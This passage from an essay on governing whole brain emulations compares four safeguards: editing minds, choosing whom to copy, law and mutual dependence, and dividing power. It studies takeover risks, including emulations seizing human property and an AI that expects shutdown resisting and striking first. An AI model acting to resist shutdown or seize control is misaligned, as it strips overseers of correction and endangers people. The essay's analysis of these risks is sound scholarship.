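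The details of the scheme are weaker than the idea. Feygin and colleagues hope that communal living would show the finalists as they really are, but the finalists would have a reason to pretend, because they would be competing for what the paper calls a form of immortality. The tedious questionnaires would already have removed many people who didn't want it badly. The exclusions cover violent convictions, serious brain injury and diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but don't mention bribery or fraud, which are much closer to the crimes that rulers commit. Aversion to conflict could also be a weakness in a ruler, who might give in to anyone who made threats.

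The researchers would also look for people who value achievement, because such people tend to be happier. But in Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which they use, achievement is closely related to power and tends to conflict with concern for everyone's welfare. Selection also can't show how a candidate would respond to great power. In the Swiss experiment, gaining power corrupted honest leaders as much as the others.

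Whoever runs the selection could still choose a friend, but they have to pick from people who already exist, and outsiders can question those people's colleagues and read their records. An editor, by contrast, can create a loyalty that no living person has ever had.

### Law instead of good motives

Hanson thinks people worry too much about what powerful minds will value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that if you had to move to a new country, you would look for one where you could prosper without fear of theft or violence, and he doubts you would consult a survey of its people's values. He thinks that when emulations or robots become far more capable than people, we will be like someone choosing where to retire, who needs neighbours that respect property.

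*Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that strangers keep the peace on a large scale mainly by making commitments and monitoring each other, and very little through empathy. It recommends that people and artificial minds live among each other and settle disputes through the same institutions. Emulations that stole from people would then weaken the law that also protects emulations from each other.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay whose author began by doubting Hanson and came round to him in part, sets out when a powerful mind would gain by taking somebody's property:

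V − C > H

Stealing a person's property pays when it is worth more to the thief than the cost of stealing it plus the value of what the owner would have produced with it. If the property is worth 100 to the thief and the owner would have produced 5 with it, theft pays unless it costs at least 95. Emulations would probably make better use of most things than people would, so the value of what owners would have produced would be small, and people's safety would depend on the cost of theft. That cost would be high if thousands of independent emulations needed the same courts, because the others would have reason to punish a thief. It would be close to zero for a single ruler who controlled the courts.

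*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a related argument about human-level AI. Its owners will want to switch off or reprogram any system that only partly shares their goals. The system will expect this and resist, so each side does best by striking first, although both would be better off at peace. Threats of further punishment hardly deter a system that already expects to be switched off. A treaty not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a destroyed party could not sue to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They argue that billions of small deals, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure, would make continued peace worth more than victory.

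An emulation that expects its makers to edit it against its will is in the same position as that AI, so compulsory editing could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. The argument for trade fits emulations less well. Salib and Goldstein think people may still have useful work even if AI systems become better at everything, because the systems' time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. But if Shulman is right about cheap copies, an emulation's time would cost little more than its hardware, and few people could compete. People would have to live on what they already owned, as Hanson's retirees do, and would have little to bargain with.

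Caplan points out that the law also has more chances to fail when minds run fast. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it a reasonable hope that emulations who share people's legal and financial systems won't rob or exterminate them. He says he can offer few guarantees. Caplan replies that if each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing people's property, the chance per human year is about 40 per cent. This assumes about 100 generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 years and emulations run a thousand times faster than people, there would be 40 a year, and the risk would be 18 per cent in the first year and 45 per cent over three. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent a year would require about 0.025 per cent per generation. The calculation treats every generation as equally risky, but laws that have lasted for centuries may be harder to overthrow.

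Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that ordinary law works because people have ordinary abilities, and that even then, very few of their lesser crimes get solved. He would ban the most dangerous advantages of uploads or allow them only on conditions such as loss of mental privacy, compulsory modification or close supervision. To enforce this, he wants a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload. He expects making uploads trustworthy to be even harder than making AI trustworthy, and to involve the "political nightmare" of persuading them all to agree.

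Dearnaley is right that ordinary police could not contain a greatly enhanced emulation, but his remedy moves the problem to the AI. A court that can outwit every emulation must itself have good motives, and whoever built it would have the same power as an editor. People would also gain less from emulations restrained only by law than from emulations with good motives. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that people would in principle be far better off with minds that wanted them to do well than with minds that merely traded with them.

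### Withholding or dividing power

The makers could avoid giving an emulation great power by using it only as an adviser and leaving the decisions to people, which would make most of the editing unnecessary. This would be hard to keep up. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain could write a year's worth of reports in nine hours, and officials who couldn't read them all might start approving its recommendations unread. Rivals might also give their own emulations more authority. Salamon calls whole brain emulation "not a stable resting point".

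Alternatively, several minds could share power. Suppose five emulations govern by majority vote, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. If their failures are independent, the chance of a corrupt majority is 0.9 per cent. If all five are copies of one person and behave alike, the chance is still 10 per cent. Even with emulations of five different people, a shared edit can undo much of the benefit. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a hidden fault in the edit corrupts all five, the total risk rises to 2.8 per cent.

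The makers could require all five to agree before any drastic action, such as starting a war. But there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five becomes corrupt, and that one could then block a decision the country urgently needed. For society at large, Dearnaley proposes that an original and all their copies share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves. This rule would not stop the owner of a million copies from buying more computers and influence than everyone else.

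A commenter on Hanson's post objects that a law everyone can accept must include ways to prevent centralised power. But dividing power between rival states or companies would bring back the competition that Shulman fears. A single world authority would ease that competition but might have terrible values. Having several different minds share one office would reduce both dangers, as long as the office had no serious rivals.

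### Which options combine

| Option | What it requires | How it fails | Can people reverse the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Knowing what to change, and editors whom others can check | Hidden side effects, or loyalty to the editors | Yes, from a saved state, but only while they control the hardware |
| Choosing whom to copy | Many volunteers and honest selectors | A good actor wins, or power changes a decent person | Yes, by replacing the emulation before it can resist |
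| Law and mutual dependence | Many independent powers that need the same courts | One power outgrows the others and no longer needs the law | Probably not |
| Withholding or dividing power | Restraint by rivals, or minds that fail independently | Officials stop checking, or the minds unite | Yes at first, but hardly once they have united |

Selecting whom to emulate and dividing power among the emulations are the easiest methods to combine. If the makers choose several people from different countries and professions, a mistake about one of them matters less. Law also requires divided power, since it restrains only a mind that still has something to fear from others. Compulsory editing is hard to reconcile with legal rights, but an emulation that can make contracts could agree to an edit in return for something it wants, and a court could enforce the agreement.

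Editing works best as a small addition to the other three. Well-chosen originals would need fewer changes, and under shared power a bad edit to one mind would do limited harm, but only if separate teams edited each mind by different methods. That would cost more and make every edit harder to test. If the makers can afford only one team, leaving some of the minds unedited would be safer than giving them all the same edit.
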